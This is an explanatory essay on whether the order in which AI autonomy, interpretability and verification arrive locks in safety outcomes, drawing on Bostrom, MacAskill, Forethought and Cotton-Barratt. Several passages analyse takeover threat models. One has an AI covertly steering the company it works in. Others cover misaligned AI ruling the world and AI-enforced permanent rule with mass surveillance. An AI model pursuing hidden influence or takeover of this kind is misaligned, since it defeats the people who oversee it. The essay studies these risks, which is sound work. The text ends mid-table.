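# Whether the order in which AI capabilities arrive locks in safety outcomes

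## What it means for an order of arrival to lock something in

AI systems are getting better at working on their own. Researchers are also learning to read what goes on inside them, and engineers and governments are building ways to check AI's work and the promises people make about AI. These areas are advancing at different speeds, so one will become dependable before the others. Some researchers believe the order could determine how safe AI is for a very long time, possibly for good. Others think that nobody can choose the order, or that people can fix a bad one afterwards.

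Two worlds could get equally capable AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) in the same year and still differ in whether the tools for inspecting those agents came first. In one world, agents run payrolls, power grids and drug trials years before anyone can look inside an agent and find out what it is trying to do. When an agent behaves oddly, its operators can do little more than watch it and question it. In the other world, the inspection tools come first. By the time agents are good enough to run a power grid, an engineer can scan one for a tendency to deceive and refuse to switch it on.

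*The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for people not to understand how AI systems work once the economy and national security depend on them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, is less worried. In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, he warned of a "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system until they fully understand how it works inside. Most technologies never meet that standard, and people judge them by whether they work reliably under real conditions. If Kapoor is right, the world without inspection tools could manage well enough, and the order would matter much less than Amodei thinks.

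### The three milestones

In this debate, a milestone is the point at which an ability becomes good enough to rely on. The ability can belong to AI or to the people overseeing it.

Autonomy is an AI system's ability to carry out long tasks in the world without a person directing each step. A homeowner relies on a builder's autonomy when they hand over the keys and come back to a finished kitchen.

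Interpretability means methods for finding out what a model is computing by examining its internals. Amodei calls the goal an "MRI for AI". He thinks questioning a model is a poor substitute when the worry is that the model may be deceptive.

Verification is checking a claim by a procedure that does not rely on trusting whoever made it. For example, a shopkeeper can check a banknote under an ultraviolet lamp without having to trust the customer. Verification tasks vary widely in difficulty. A computer can check a proof line by line, or check that a program meets its specification. Checking that a company is running the same model its auditors tested is a different task, as is checking that a country is keeping an agreement. Anyone who says verification has arrived should therefore specify what can be verified.

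Some milestones also depend on others. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill considers two countries that want AI systems to enforce a treaty between them. Each would have to verify that all of the other's military and law-enforcement AIs were aligned with the treaty. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, given future advances in interpretability. Verifying that kind of agreement may therefore have to wait for those advances, so some orders of arrival may never have been possible.

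Whether a tool is "good enough to rely on" is also a matter of degree. Amodei grants that every advance in interpretability helps somewhat with diagnosing models. A tool might be dependable for a chatbot but useless for an agent running a laboratory, and which milestone came first would then depend on the system being considered.

### Order, gradualness and date

The Effective Altruism Forum post *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes three things people may want when they want AI to slow down. A reader's comment on the post gives examples from biotechnology. Ordering matters for cheap benchtop DNA printers, which would be safer if decent screening mechanisms came first. The commenter would like gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, to be released gradually so that there is time to observe the effects.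 Distance from now matters for heritable editing of human genes, because many people want a society-wide conversation before it happens.

Capabilities can arrive earlier or later without changing their order. Suppose, for illustration, that reliable autonomy is four years away and reliable interpretability is six. Delaying both by five years would move them to years nine and eleven, and doubling the speed of progress on both would move them to years two and three. Autonomy would still arrive first in either case. The order reverses only if a change affects the two unevenly. For example, if autonomy were delayed by three years and interpretability were not delayed, interpretability would arrive in year six and autonomy in year seven.

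So a later date is at best a proxy for a better order. But it also leaves time for norms, laws and protective work that nobody has thought of yet, which the post describes as less targeted protection than a particular sequence but also less brittle. Gradual progress gives people warnings and lets them do safety work with a clearer picture of what they are guarding against. It also makes protections more likely to arrive before the dangerous stage, so some of its value comes from improving the order.

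Actual proposals mix these. Amodei thinks AI progress can't be stopped but its order can be changed. He would have the United States use part of a one- or two-year lead over China to get interpretability ready, which is a delay meant to change the order. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed what it calls "pacing" for AI that automates AI research, with no set dates. Analysts would specify beforehand which activities are likely to pose severe risks. If an activity crossed the threshold, incentives would shift resources away from it and into safety work or wider use of AI.

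Uneven acceleration can also disrupt an order that would otherwise have been fine. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that automated research could speed up both capabilities and safety work. Safety is harder to measure and so may be harder to accelerate, in which case offensive abilities could arrive before the defences against them.

### Lock-in without a frozen world

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the definition of lock-in that MacAskill considers the best available. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability. One of the paper's examples is human extinction. In another, independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions, making global coordination permanently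 infeasible.

Finnveden and colleagues mean the uncertainty of an extremely well-informed observer, who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still has to treat the weather as random. Signing a secret treaty might therefore lock something in, while a newspaper that later exposes the treaty locks in nothing because it only reduces its readers' uncertainty.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) tied lock-in to things that are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it requires specifying who would make the change and what options they have, which is awkward when the "who" is an AI designed to dislike certain changes. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for a very long time. Lock-in is also not necessarily bad, since an order in which protection arrives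 first might lock in a good result.

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" and sets three conditions for it. The effect must be one that could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently. It must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan. And it must predictably change how good one should expect the future to be. He sees no sharp line between this and lock-in, since nobody has said how large a drop in uncertainty counts as "significant".

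Neither account requires the world to stop changing. A society can be locked into an endless cycle of boom and bust. MacAskill writes that if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligent AI, which of them had won could still matter in the long run, even if the winner's system of government changed dramatically over time. He also wants to count cases where the people in power could change course whenever they liked but never do. If people handed their work to AI agents before they could inspect them, they might replace the models every few months and rewrite their laws every year. Their society would still be locked in if none of these changes ever led to agents that people can inspect.

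### Early events and their order

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (Paul David, 1985), which made path dependence famous among economists, applied the term to sequences in which "temporally remote events", including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. This definition is broad enough to include cases where early events matter but their order does not.

Scott Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, used a toy model to show that past events can shape an outcome even when their order does not matter. An urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. Depending on the draws, the mix can settle at 80 per cent maroon, 63 per cent or any other share, but the order of the draws makes no difference. Three maroons and then a brown have a probability of 1/2 × 2/3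 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is 1/20. A brown and then three maroons have a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Both sequences leave the same balls in the urn, so the probabilities of later draws are the same too. Page calls such a process "phat dependent", scrambling the letters of "path", and keeps "path dependent" for processes in which swapping two events can change what follows.

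If AI safety outcomes depend only on whether interpretability ever becomes reliable, then its arriving after autonomy does no lasting harm. Someone who thinks the order matters has to claim that autonomy followed by interpretability leads to a different outcome than interpretability followed by autonomy, even though both end up in place either way.

If the urn's rule is changed so that each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, every draw still depends on the earlier ones, but any surplus corrects itself and the mix always tends toward half and half. As Page puts it, history can matter at every moment and not matter in the long run. A standard theorem gives sufficient conditions for this. If a process has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and can get from any state to any other, however improbable the route, then its long-run distribution of outcomes is the same wherever it began.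 Anyone who claims a permanent effect of order therefore has to say which condition fails. Extinction breaks the last condition, because no route leads back. Lesser disasters are harder to place, and the theorem sets no limit on how long a return can take, so it would still apply if recovery took ten million years.

Philosophers of biology have studied the same question under the name of contingency. *Historicity and explanation* (Ereshefsky and Turner, 2019) sets out two senses of the term that John Beatty distinguished. An event is contingent per se if it might not have happened, and it is contingent upon an earlier event if it causally depends on that event. An earlier event can be contingent per se without the later outcome being contingent upon it. *Replaying Life's Tape* (Beatty, 2006) gives the example of a marble at the bottom of a bowl. Somebody might have dropped the marble anywhere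 else inside the lip, and it would still have rolled to the same spot.

Biologists can sometimes test for this by comparing groups that evolved separately. Anolis lizards diversified independently on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, and the same body types, such as a short-legged one adapted to twigs, evolved on multiple islands. AI has only one history, so evidence about the order in which its capabilities arrive has to come from other technologies and from AI's own past.

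### Four tests

Eric Desjardins, whose account Ereshefsky and Turner also discuss, describes dependence in terms of probability, so that changing earlier events changes the chances of later ones. We can describe the dispute about AI in the same terms. Let r be the chance that interpretability arrives before autonomy, p the chance of a safe outcome if it does, and q the chance of a safe outcome if it doesn't. The overall chance of a safe outcome is then rp + (1 − r)q, and four tests follow.

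1. Could the order have been different? It could if r was neither 0 nor 1.
2. Does the outcome depend on the order? It does if p and q differ. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) gives a general reason why they might: early changes affect who has power, how people think about AI and what tools they have for the next problem.
3. Does the effect last? Measure p and q again after ten years, a century, a million years. If the gap closes, the order mattered only for a while.
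4. Can anyone choose the order? Somebody has to be able to move r, and has to know which way to move it.

If r is 0.5, p is 0.8 and q is 0.4, the chance of a safe outcome is 0.6. Raising r to 0.7 increases that chance to 0.68. The gain is the change in r multiplied by the gap between p and q, so the effort is wasted if r doesn't change or if p and q are equal. This made-up example shows path dependence without much lock-in, because the outcome is still quite uncertain once the order is known. For lock-in in the sense of Finnveden and colleagues, p and q would each have to be close to 0 or 1.

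Choice needs its own test because some things, like a coin toss, could turn out differently without anyone controlling the result. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) separates choice from openness less sharply. It defines persistence as how long a feature of the world lasts, and contingency as how much of that feature's value one can attribute to a particular agent's decision or some other originating event. For AI, it helps to separate the agent from the event, because many people who think the order could have been different doubt that any company or government could have changed it. MacAskill's condition about predictable value also belongs under choice, because being able to change the order doesn't help someone who cannot tell which order is better.

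Four positions dominate the argument, and they answer the tests differently.

| Position | Could the order differ? | Does the outcome depend on it? | Does the effect last? | Can anyone choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order is decisive | Yes | Yes | Usually yes | Yes |
| A bad order could become permanent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No fixed view |
| The order cannot be chosen | Often no | No fixed view | No fixed view | No |
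| Mistakes of order can be repaired | No fixed view | For a while | No | No fixed view |

The only direct contradiction about lasting effects is between the claim that they are permanent and the claim that they can be repaired. A person can consistently believe that the order decides everything and that nobody can choose it. People who campaign for protective capabilities to come first have the most to prove, because their case depends on almost every claim in the argument and opponents need to refute only one.

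The claim that nobody can choose the order has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the technology itself fixes the sequence, so r was always 0 or 1. In the weak form, the sequence was open, but competition between companies and countries prevents anyone from changing it. Forethought tentatively rejects both, suggesting that the order "might be pretty malleable" if people invest more in some technologies than in others. Evidence that the sequence could have been different would refute the strong form but not the weak one.

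## The view that the order is decisive and protection must come first

People who want protection to come first usually assume that someone will eventually build the dangerous technology, so they aim to have the defences ready by then. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival.

Bostrom doubted that bans would work. Because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, any feasible technology with large commercial potential will probably get built. Imperfectly enforced rules may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, where "even a single breach could be terminal". People can still influence how quickly different technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore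 wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

On this view, the order matters because dangerous knowledge spreads and is extremely hard to contain once many people have it. For nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted a world in which "defense systems are deployed before offensive capabilities become available to many independent powers". In biology, he favoured work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear, and wanted to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

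Bostrom considered a case in which a leading laboratory builds an assembler, a machine that can make almost any solid structure atom by atom. Designs for destructive replicators are already on the internet, other laboratories are close behind, and a reliable defence is much harder to build than the weapon. He thought nations should restrict assemblers until the defences were in place. If a country refused to join and all persuasion failed, he thought the others would have to use force, even a pre-emptive strike, a position that only makes sense for someone who thinks the wrong order could end the world.

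In the same paper, Bostrom recommended getting superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, early. People would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and it could advise them on policy. It would also speed up nanotechnology, leaving less time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception Bostrom allowed was if copying human minds into computers was the best route to superintelligence, because nanotechnology would make the copying much easier.

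The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. He also points out that if superintelligence helped attackers more than defenders, getting it early would make the nanotechnology problem worse.

### Which danger to face first

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) worked out the argument about order in more detail and added reasons to wait. He first answered the objection that steering technology is futile because people will eventually invent everything feasible. The explainer *Differential technological development* quotes his reply: "What matters is not only whether a technology is developed, but also when", by whom and in what context. So someone can believe that every feasible technology will arrive and still care about the order.

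He still saw a case for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, because superintelligence could then help humanity manage the risks of nanotechnology. In the reverse order, humanity would have to survive nanotechnology unaided and then face the risks of superintelligence as well. Suppose people have a 90 per cent chance of surviving nanotechnology unaided and a 70 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the risk from nanotechnology, their overall chance is 70 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent, so it can make sense to hurry the more dangerous of two technologies.

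The answer changes if waiting makes superintelligence safer. If the extra years of research raised the chance of surviving it from 70 to 80 per cent, the overall chance of survival with nanotechnology first would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. Nanotechnology first becomes the better order once the chance of surviving superintelligence rises above about 78 per cent. Bostrom thought the risk would probably decline over several decades, partly because researchers had only recently begun to work on controlling such a system. The best order then depends on how much safety work people would do in the extra time, not only on how dangerous each technology is.

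Developing one technology can also tend to lead to another, which Bostrom called a technology coupling. His example was whole brain emulation, a working copy of a particular human brain in software. Suppose somebody thinks emulation is the safest route to machine intelligence, ordinary AI the next safest, and "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates parts of the brain without copying it faithfully, the least safe. Funding emulation research might produce enough neuroscience for someone to build neuromorphic AI before anyone finished an emulation. The funder would then have helped bring about the outcome they considered worst, when doing nothing would have led to ordinary AI, their second choice.

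Even a successful emulation might only postpone the problem, because a second transition, from emulations to AI, could follow. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*, emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but the total risk across both transitions is unclear. Interpretability could raise a similar difficulty if learning to read a model's internals also taught engineers to build more autonomous models, because extra money for interpretability would then bring both advances forward.

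### Time spent exposed

Whether to hurry or wait depends partly on the kind of risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular situation, so it accumulates over time. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a transition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. Bostrom compared it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

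He judged the background state risk to be low and the step to superintelligence to be very dangerous. A decade's delay would then add little risk and leave more time to prepare. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in *Superintelligence 27*, doubted that the background risk is low. Astronomers can detect around 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen signs of a civilisation spreading among them, so something seems to stop civilisations from doing so. A runaway superintelligence colonising space would be just as visible as its makers, which suggests that such AI is not the obstacle. If the obstacle lies in humanity's future, it may well be a hazard that comes before superintelligence, and delay would keep people exposed to it. This argument for speed depends on the obstacle being in the future, but it could equally be something humanity has already got past, such as the origin of life.

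*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) cites a simple model by Binder (2021) that weighs the risk of an unsafe launch against the background hazard, the risk of some other catastrophe while waiting. In the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Suppose another year of work would raise the chance of a safe launch from 80 to 84 per cent, a proportional gain of 5 per cent. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of some other catastrophe during that year is below about 4.8 per cent.

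If AI agents can work unsupervised before anyone can reliably inspect them or check what they do, the gap creates a state risk, meaning one that builds up for as long as the gap lasts. If the chance of catastrophe were 5 per cent in each year of the gap (an invented figure), a two-year gap would carry a risk of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent, and a five-year gap would carry 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 per cent. If oversight arrives before autonomy, there is no gap and this particular risk is zero.

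| Length of the gap | Total risk at 2% a year | Total risk at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.0% | 9.75% |
| 5 years | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| 10 years | 18.3% | 40.1% |

Five years at an annual risk of 2 per cent are about as dangerous as two years at 5 per cent. People who cannot shorten the gap might therefore do nearly as well by making each year of it safer, for instance by keeping agents away from power grids and weapons.

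The calculation also gives some support to speeding everything up. In the earlier example, reliable autonomy arrived two years before reliable interpretability. Delaying both equally leaves that gap, and its 9.75 per cent risk, unchanged. Developing both twice as fast shortens the gap to one year and cuts the risk to 5 per cent. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue more generally that accelerating every sector equally means spending less time at each level of technology, and that a richer society is willing to give up more for safety. They expect acceleration to raise the overall risk only if policy fails very badly or the acceleration is itself a source of danger.

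For AI, whether a faster passage is safer depends on what produces the 5 per cent. If it comes from accidents and misuse that are about equally likely in any given month, a faster passage is safer. If it comes from each new ability that agents acquire, acquiring the same abilities in half the time roughly doubles the yearly risk, which cancels the benefit of speed. Getting oversight first removes the gap in either case, so it is the more robust proposal, provided that its supporters can carry it out.

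None of this requires lock-in. A five-year gap makes a month-long failure of the banking system more likely, for example, but once a world has its banks running again and has its inspection tools, it is in much the same position as a world that had the tools from the start. Human extinction would lock in the outcome, because the worlds that suffered it could never catch up. The bad order would make extinction more likely and so permanently lower the chance of a good future, but 77.4 per cent of worlds would still come through a five-year gap unharmed.

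### The safety tax

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who works on the long-term risks of AI, gives a reason to care about order that applies to AI in particular. Building a system safely takes extra investment, which he calls a safety tax. Most technologies have little effect on people's ability to make this investment. Better solar panels, for example, do not help anyone do safety research or negotiate a treaty. AI might help with both, so the AI that people already have affects how hard it is to make the next generation safe.

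People who hold this view expect that AI will eventually do most of the research on both making AI more capable and making it safe. How much useful research a developer gets will then depend on how much money it spends and how well AI does each kind of research. The safety tax rises if AI becomes good at capabilities research first and falls if it becomes good at safety research first.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a developer needs one unit of safety work for every unit of capabilities work. If the two cost the same without AI's help, it would spend half its research budget on safety. If AI then made capabilities research ten times as productive and safety research only twice as productive, the developer would have to spend 83 per cent of its budget on safety to keep the same balance. With the multipliers reversed, 17 per cent would be enough. A company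 that could afford to spend 17 per cent might refuse to spend 83 per cent, especially if its competitors were not spending that much.

AI could also help rival companies or governments reach agreements, which would make them more willing to invest heavily in safety. But they need that help before the required investment peaks. A system for verifying an agreement to slow down would be much less useful if it arrived after the most dangerous stage.

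Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to be highest for mildly to moderately superintelligent systems, which are strong enough to do enormous damage while the methods for making them safe are still immature. An AI that is only about as good as humans at research and planning would find it hard to build an independent base of power or set up a leading AI laboratory in secret. It might hide inside an existing company and steer its work, but the company could look for signs of this and would hold most of the hard power. By the time anyone builds a strongly superintelligent system, researchers and their AI assistants will probably have learned a lot about building safe ones. He thinks there must be ways to structure a mind so that it thinks usefully and safely without much supervision, and that continued research would probably find them.

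The middle period is also when safety and capabilities research are most likely to advance at different rates. Before it, automation advances at roughly human speed, so no field can get far ahead of the others. After it, AI can probably automate every field well, and progress depends on how people allocate computing power. During it, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and poor at others. Cotton-Barratt shares the worry that capabilities research would advance faster because safety is harder to measure, though he considers that forecast tentative.

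If he is right about the peak, the calculation above is too simple because it assumes a constant yearly risk. Two years at a 15 per cent yearly risk carry a total risk of 27.75 per cent, which is higher than that of five years at 5 per cent. A short gap in the middle period could therefore do more harm than a longer one at the beginning. He would keep up safety work on early human-level systems, since nobody can do it later. He would also start now on the political work needed for a high tax, and speed up uses of AI that might help people through the middle period.

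The early part of his picture is less secure than it looks because it relies on companies being able to find an AI that is working against them from the inside. If their inspection tools are too weak for that, the tax is already high when the first human-level agents arrive. His argument therefore assumes that some useful interpretability, or another dependable way of catching such an AI, arrives early. He also allows that a new kind of AI could make the accumulated safety methods obsolete, in which case the tax might not fall as he expects.

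### Three paths

Forethought applies the same reasoning to society as a whole, by asking which large effect of AI comes first. It describes three possible paths.

Forethought describes a path it calls a silent intelligence explosion, in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it rapidly improve itself. Extremely capable agents then appear in a world much like today's, with the same institutions and few new tools. Forethought considers this path unusually dangerous. Someone who expected it should prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown to lengthen the critical period. They could leave most other problems until superintelligent AI was available to help.

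In a turbocharged economy, AI takes on more and more ambitious tasks across many industries before the intelligence explosion begins. People learn by trial and error how to manage agents of roughly human ability. Research speeds up but still needs humans. Many workers lose their jobs, and some owners become extremely rich. Society might end up wealthier, more experienced and more willing to pay for safety, but it might also end up with a large unemployed class, new weapons and a small elite making the decisions. Forethought recommends working on legal and technical rules for agents, and on keeping power balanced and liberal governments legitimate.

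The remaining path, epistemics first, begins with AI that changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. AI becomes a kind of infrastructure that more autonomous systems later connect to. People would understand their situation far better than anyone can now, and they might be able to reach agreements on a scale that is unrealistic today. The danger is that the same infrastructure could mislead them. Forethought recommends laying the groundwork for ambitious coordination and finding ways to measure which AI tools deserve trust.

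These paths complicate the rule that oversight should come before autonomy. In the turbocharged economy, agents become fairly autonomous early, and people learn to oversee the stronger ones that follow by practicing on them. Early autonomy could be protective there if the first failures are small enough to learn from. On the silent path, people get no such practice. Anyone who argues that protection must come first would therefore need to say how much autonomy is too much before the inspection tools are ready.

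Forethought thinks many people who plan for AI are implicitly betting on the silent path. It doubts that bet because existing systems already seem close to the kind that could transform parts of society, and technologies rarely improve in huge sudden jumps. It adds that only people alive before the first transformation can prepare for it, whereas later ones will have more people working on them and far more help from AI. These are reasons to pay attention to early changes, but they do not show how much safer one sequence would be than another. Forethought is more confident that the sequence matters than about which sequence to expect.

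### Protection before capability or before deployment

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, took up a version of this view in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted faster progress on technologies that favour defenders, in areas such as biosecurity and computer security, but he distrusted schemes that would concentrate power in one company or government. A supporter of his version would therefore have more reason to hesitate over surveillance than Bostrom did in 2002, when he listed it among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously because it could help to enforce rules.

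People who agree that protection should come first can still disagree about what it has to come before. One proposal would put it before the dangerous capability itself. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but wants to give the world time to prepare.

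In his 2026 paper, Bostrom puts protection ahead of full deployment instead. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to move quickly until developers have AGI (AI that can do most of what people can) and then pause briefly before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers can study the actual system, so a pause then achieves more than an equally long one earlier. Developers could therefore build autonomous agents in the laboratory before they had the means to inspect them, as long as those means were ready before they released the agents.

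One of Bostrom's models adds safety tests. Researchers run another test each time their work has cut the system's risk by a further 20 per cent, and use the results to decide whether to launch or keep working. The tests can identify a terrible system but usually cannot distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Even so, being able to react to them improves the outcome, because safer systems launch sooner and riskier ones launch later. Bostrom warns that this benefit depends on decision-makers being willing and able to act on a failed test. A company with a finished product and a rival close behind might not act on one.

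Another reason he prefers short delays is that he counts only the interests of people alive now. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, thanks to medicine that stops ageing. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, a launch raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. In later versions of the model, some delay is best when safety work is making good progress, but usually no more than a few years unless the starting risk is very high.

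Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper disclaims the view that counting only existing people is correct, all things considered. Whether future generations count makes a large difference. Bostrom's 2003 work concluded that if they do, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction.

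## The view that a bad order could become permanent

A world that survives a dangerous gap between autonomy and oversight might still never recover from it, because somebody could use the gap to take control and keep it. People who hold this view think advanced AI could let a government, a company or an AI system preserve its goals for far longer than any dynasty or church has. On this view, the order of arrival matters because it affects who is in charge when such control becomes possible.

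Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could weaken four causes of instability in past states: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. Without such a change, history seems to count against permanence. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire about a century.

### How an early state could last

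Writing preserves goals poorly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, about a dilemma that a new technology has created. But an AI could spend years discussing a constitution with its drafters, and later generations could ask it about new cases.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that computers can store such a mind exactly. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong between checks, independently of the others. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of an error drops to about 3 in 10,000, and with five copies it drops to about 1 in 100,000. Keeping copies on different continents protects them from earthquakes and fires, so only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

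An AI that does useful work also has to learn, and learning might change its goals even if its original data is stored without errors. Finnveden and colleagues cannot rule this out, so they describe safeguards. In a hard case, an institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needed to know and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could question the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the Constitution. The institution could also give several copies the evidence in different orders and see whether they agreed. It could regularly reset the AIs that did routine work, and have relatively unchanged copies supervise those that had learned a lot. If it still feared that the AIs' goals would change, it could ban risky lines of philosophy or halt technological progress.

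The institution would have to deal with hostile people too. Finnveden and colleagues assume it starts with no serious military or economic rival. At the extreme, it could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight AI chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, and the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade. Finnveden and colleagues suspect much less surveillance would be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space to found a rival.

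They are confident that an institution could store its goals and defend itself against disruption, but less sure that it could prevent every kind of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. These claims are about what is feasible, and are little guide to whether anyone would do it.

MacAskill adds several ways the normal sources of change could disappear. One is that leaders might stop dying. If Stalin could have copied his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The evidence on how much leaders' deaths matter is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would rule for only four more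 years if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently fall for other reasons, so loyal AI soldiers might do more to keep a dictator in power than a longer life would.

Rulers could also design their successors. Most new minds after AGI will probably be AIs, and their makers will be able to choose what those AIs want. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens built to approve of the regime. MacAskill thinks values could also become permanent without a dictator. If moral progress depends on new generations seeing things afresh, a well-meaning society could end it by giving its successors the morals it holds now.

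New inventions have often upset old regimes, but they would stop doing so at technological maturity, when people have discovered essentially everything there is to discover. Competition between countries would end if one of them came to dominate. A world dictator might still give up power or change their mind, but MacAskill thinks serious reflection would become less likely, since a dictator would never have to listen to an opposing view.

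Several powers could also last side by side if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill's main example is space. If nobody can conquer a defended star system, the first owners can keep theirs indefinitely. The first owners would be whoever was most powerful when settlement began if star systems went to the first to claim them, or whoever was richest if they were auctioned. Settlement could begin soon after an AI-driven boom in technology, because a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way.

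### Lock-in escape velocity

The point of no return could come well before anyone has all the technologies needed to hold power permanently. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their position for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether leaders can hold power permanently depends on how their risk of losing it changes over time. Suppose they face a 10 per cent risk in each period. If every period is ten years long, they have a 35 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If the first period is ten years long and each later one is twice as long as the one before, they have a 17 per cent chance of lasting 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years. If the risk also halves each period, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, they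 have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

MacAskill's historical examples show that rulers want to entrench themselves. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. But it is much harder for rulers to make each period of power last longer than the one before. MacAskill's best candidate for this is the United States Constitution, which has preserved recognisable versions of its framers' values for over 250 years. If the United States reached superintelligence first and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, its founders would have shaped the very long-run future.

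Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar build-up and explain why it would be easy to begin. A group could spread the cost over centuries, improve its technology along the way, and start before deciding exactly what to preserve. Leaders might also want stability for selfish reasons, because AGI could cause decades' worth of upheaval in a year and they would want to survive it.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning how spread out the possible outcomes are, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. An event that cut the variance by a third would move the probability of the good outcome from 50 per cent to about 79 or 21 per cent, depending on how the event went. That is a large shift, but it would leave a lot undecided. The estimate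 is MacAskill's personal judgement and covers everything that might happen this century, so the order in which AI capabilities arrive could account for only part of the fall.

### The double role of interpretability

Finnveden and colleagues warn that if people keep building more capable AI systems without learning to align them, misaligned AI could end up ruling the world. Interpretability helps protect against this permanent disaster, because an engineer who can read an AI's goals has a chance of catching a misaligned system before it is powerful enough to resist.

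Interpretability would also be valuable to a dictator. An army of autonomous machines is dangerous to its owner if nobody can tell whether it might turn on him. Human armies already pose this risk, and many regimes have fallen because their own soldiers launched a coup or let one happen. A ruler with reliable interpretability could check every machine for disloyalty and then do without human supporters. So if autonomy arrives before interpretability, an AI takeover becomes more likely, but permanent human dictatorship may become harder.

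A dictator might also be able to entrench a regime before a competitive AI industry could make itself safe. Finnveden and colleagues note that lock-in requires only a relatively simple version of alignment. Human-level AI would be good enough, and a dominant institution could ban rival systems. It could therefore use slow and expensive methods that a company in a race could not, such as studying a single model for months. If that is right, interpretability could be good enough to entrench a regime some years before it was good enough to make commercial AI safe.

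The effect of getting interpretability early would then depend on how widely people shared power at the time.

| When agents become autonomous | Chance of AI takeover | Chance of permanent rule by a small group | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
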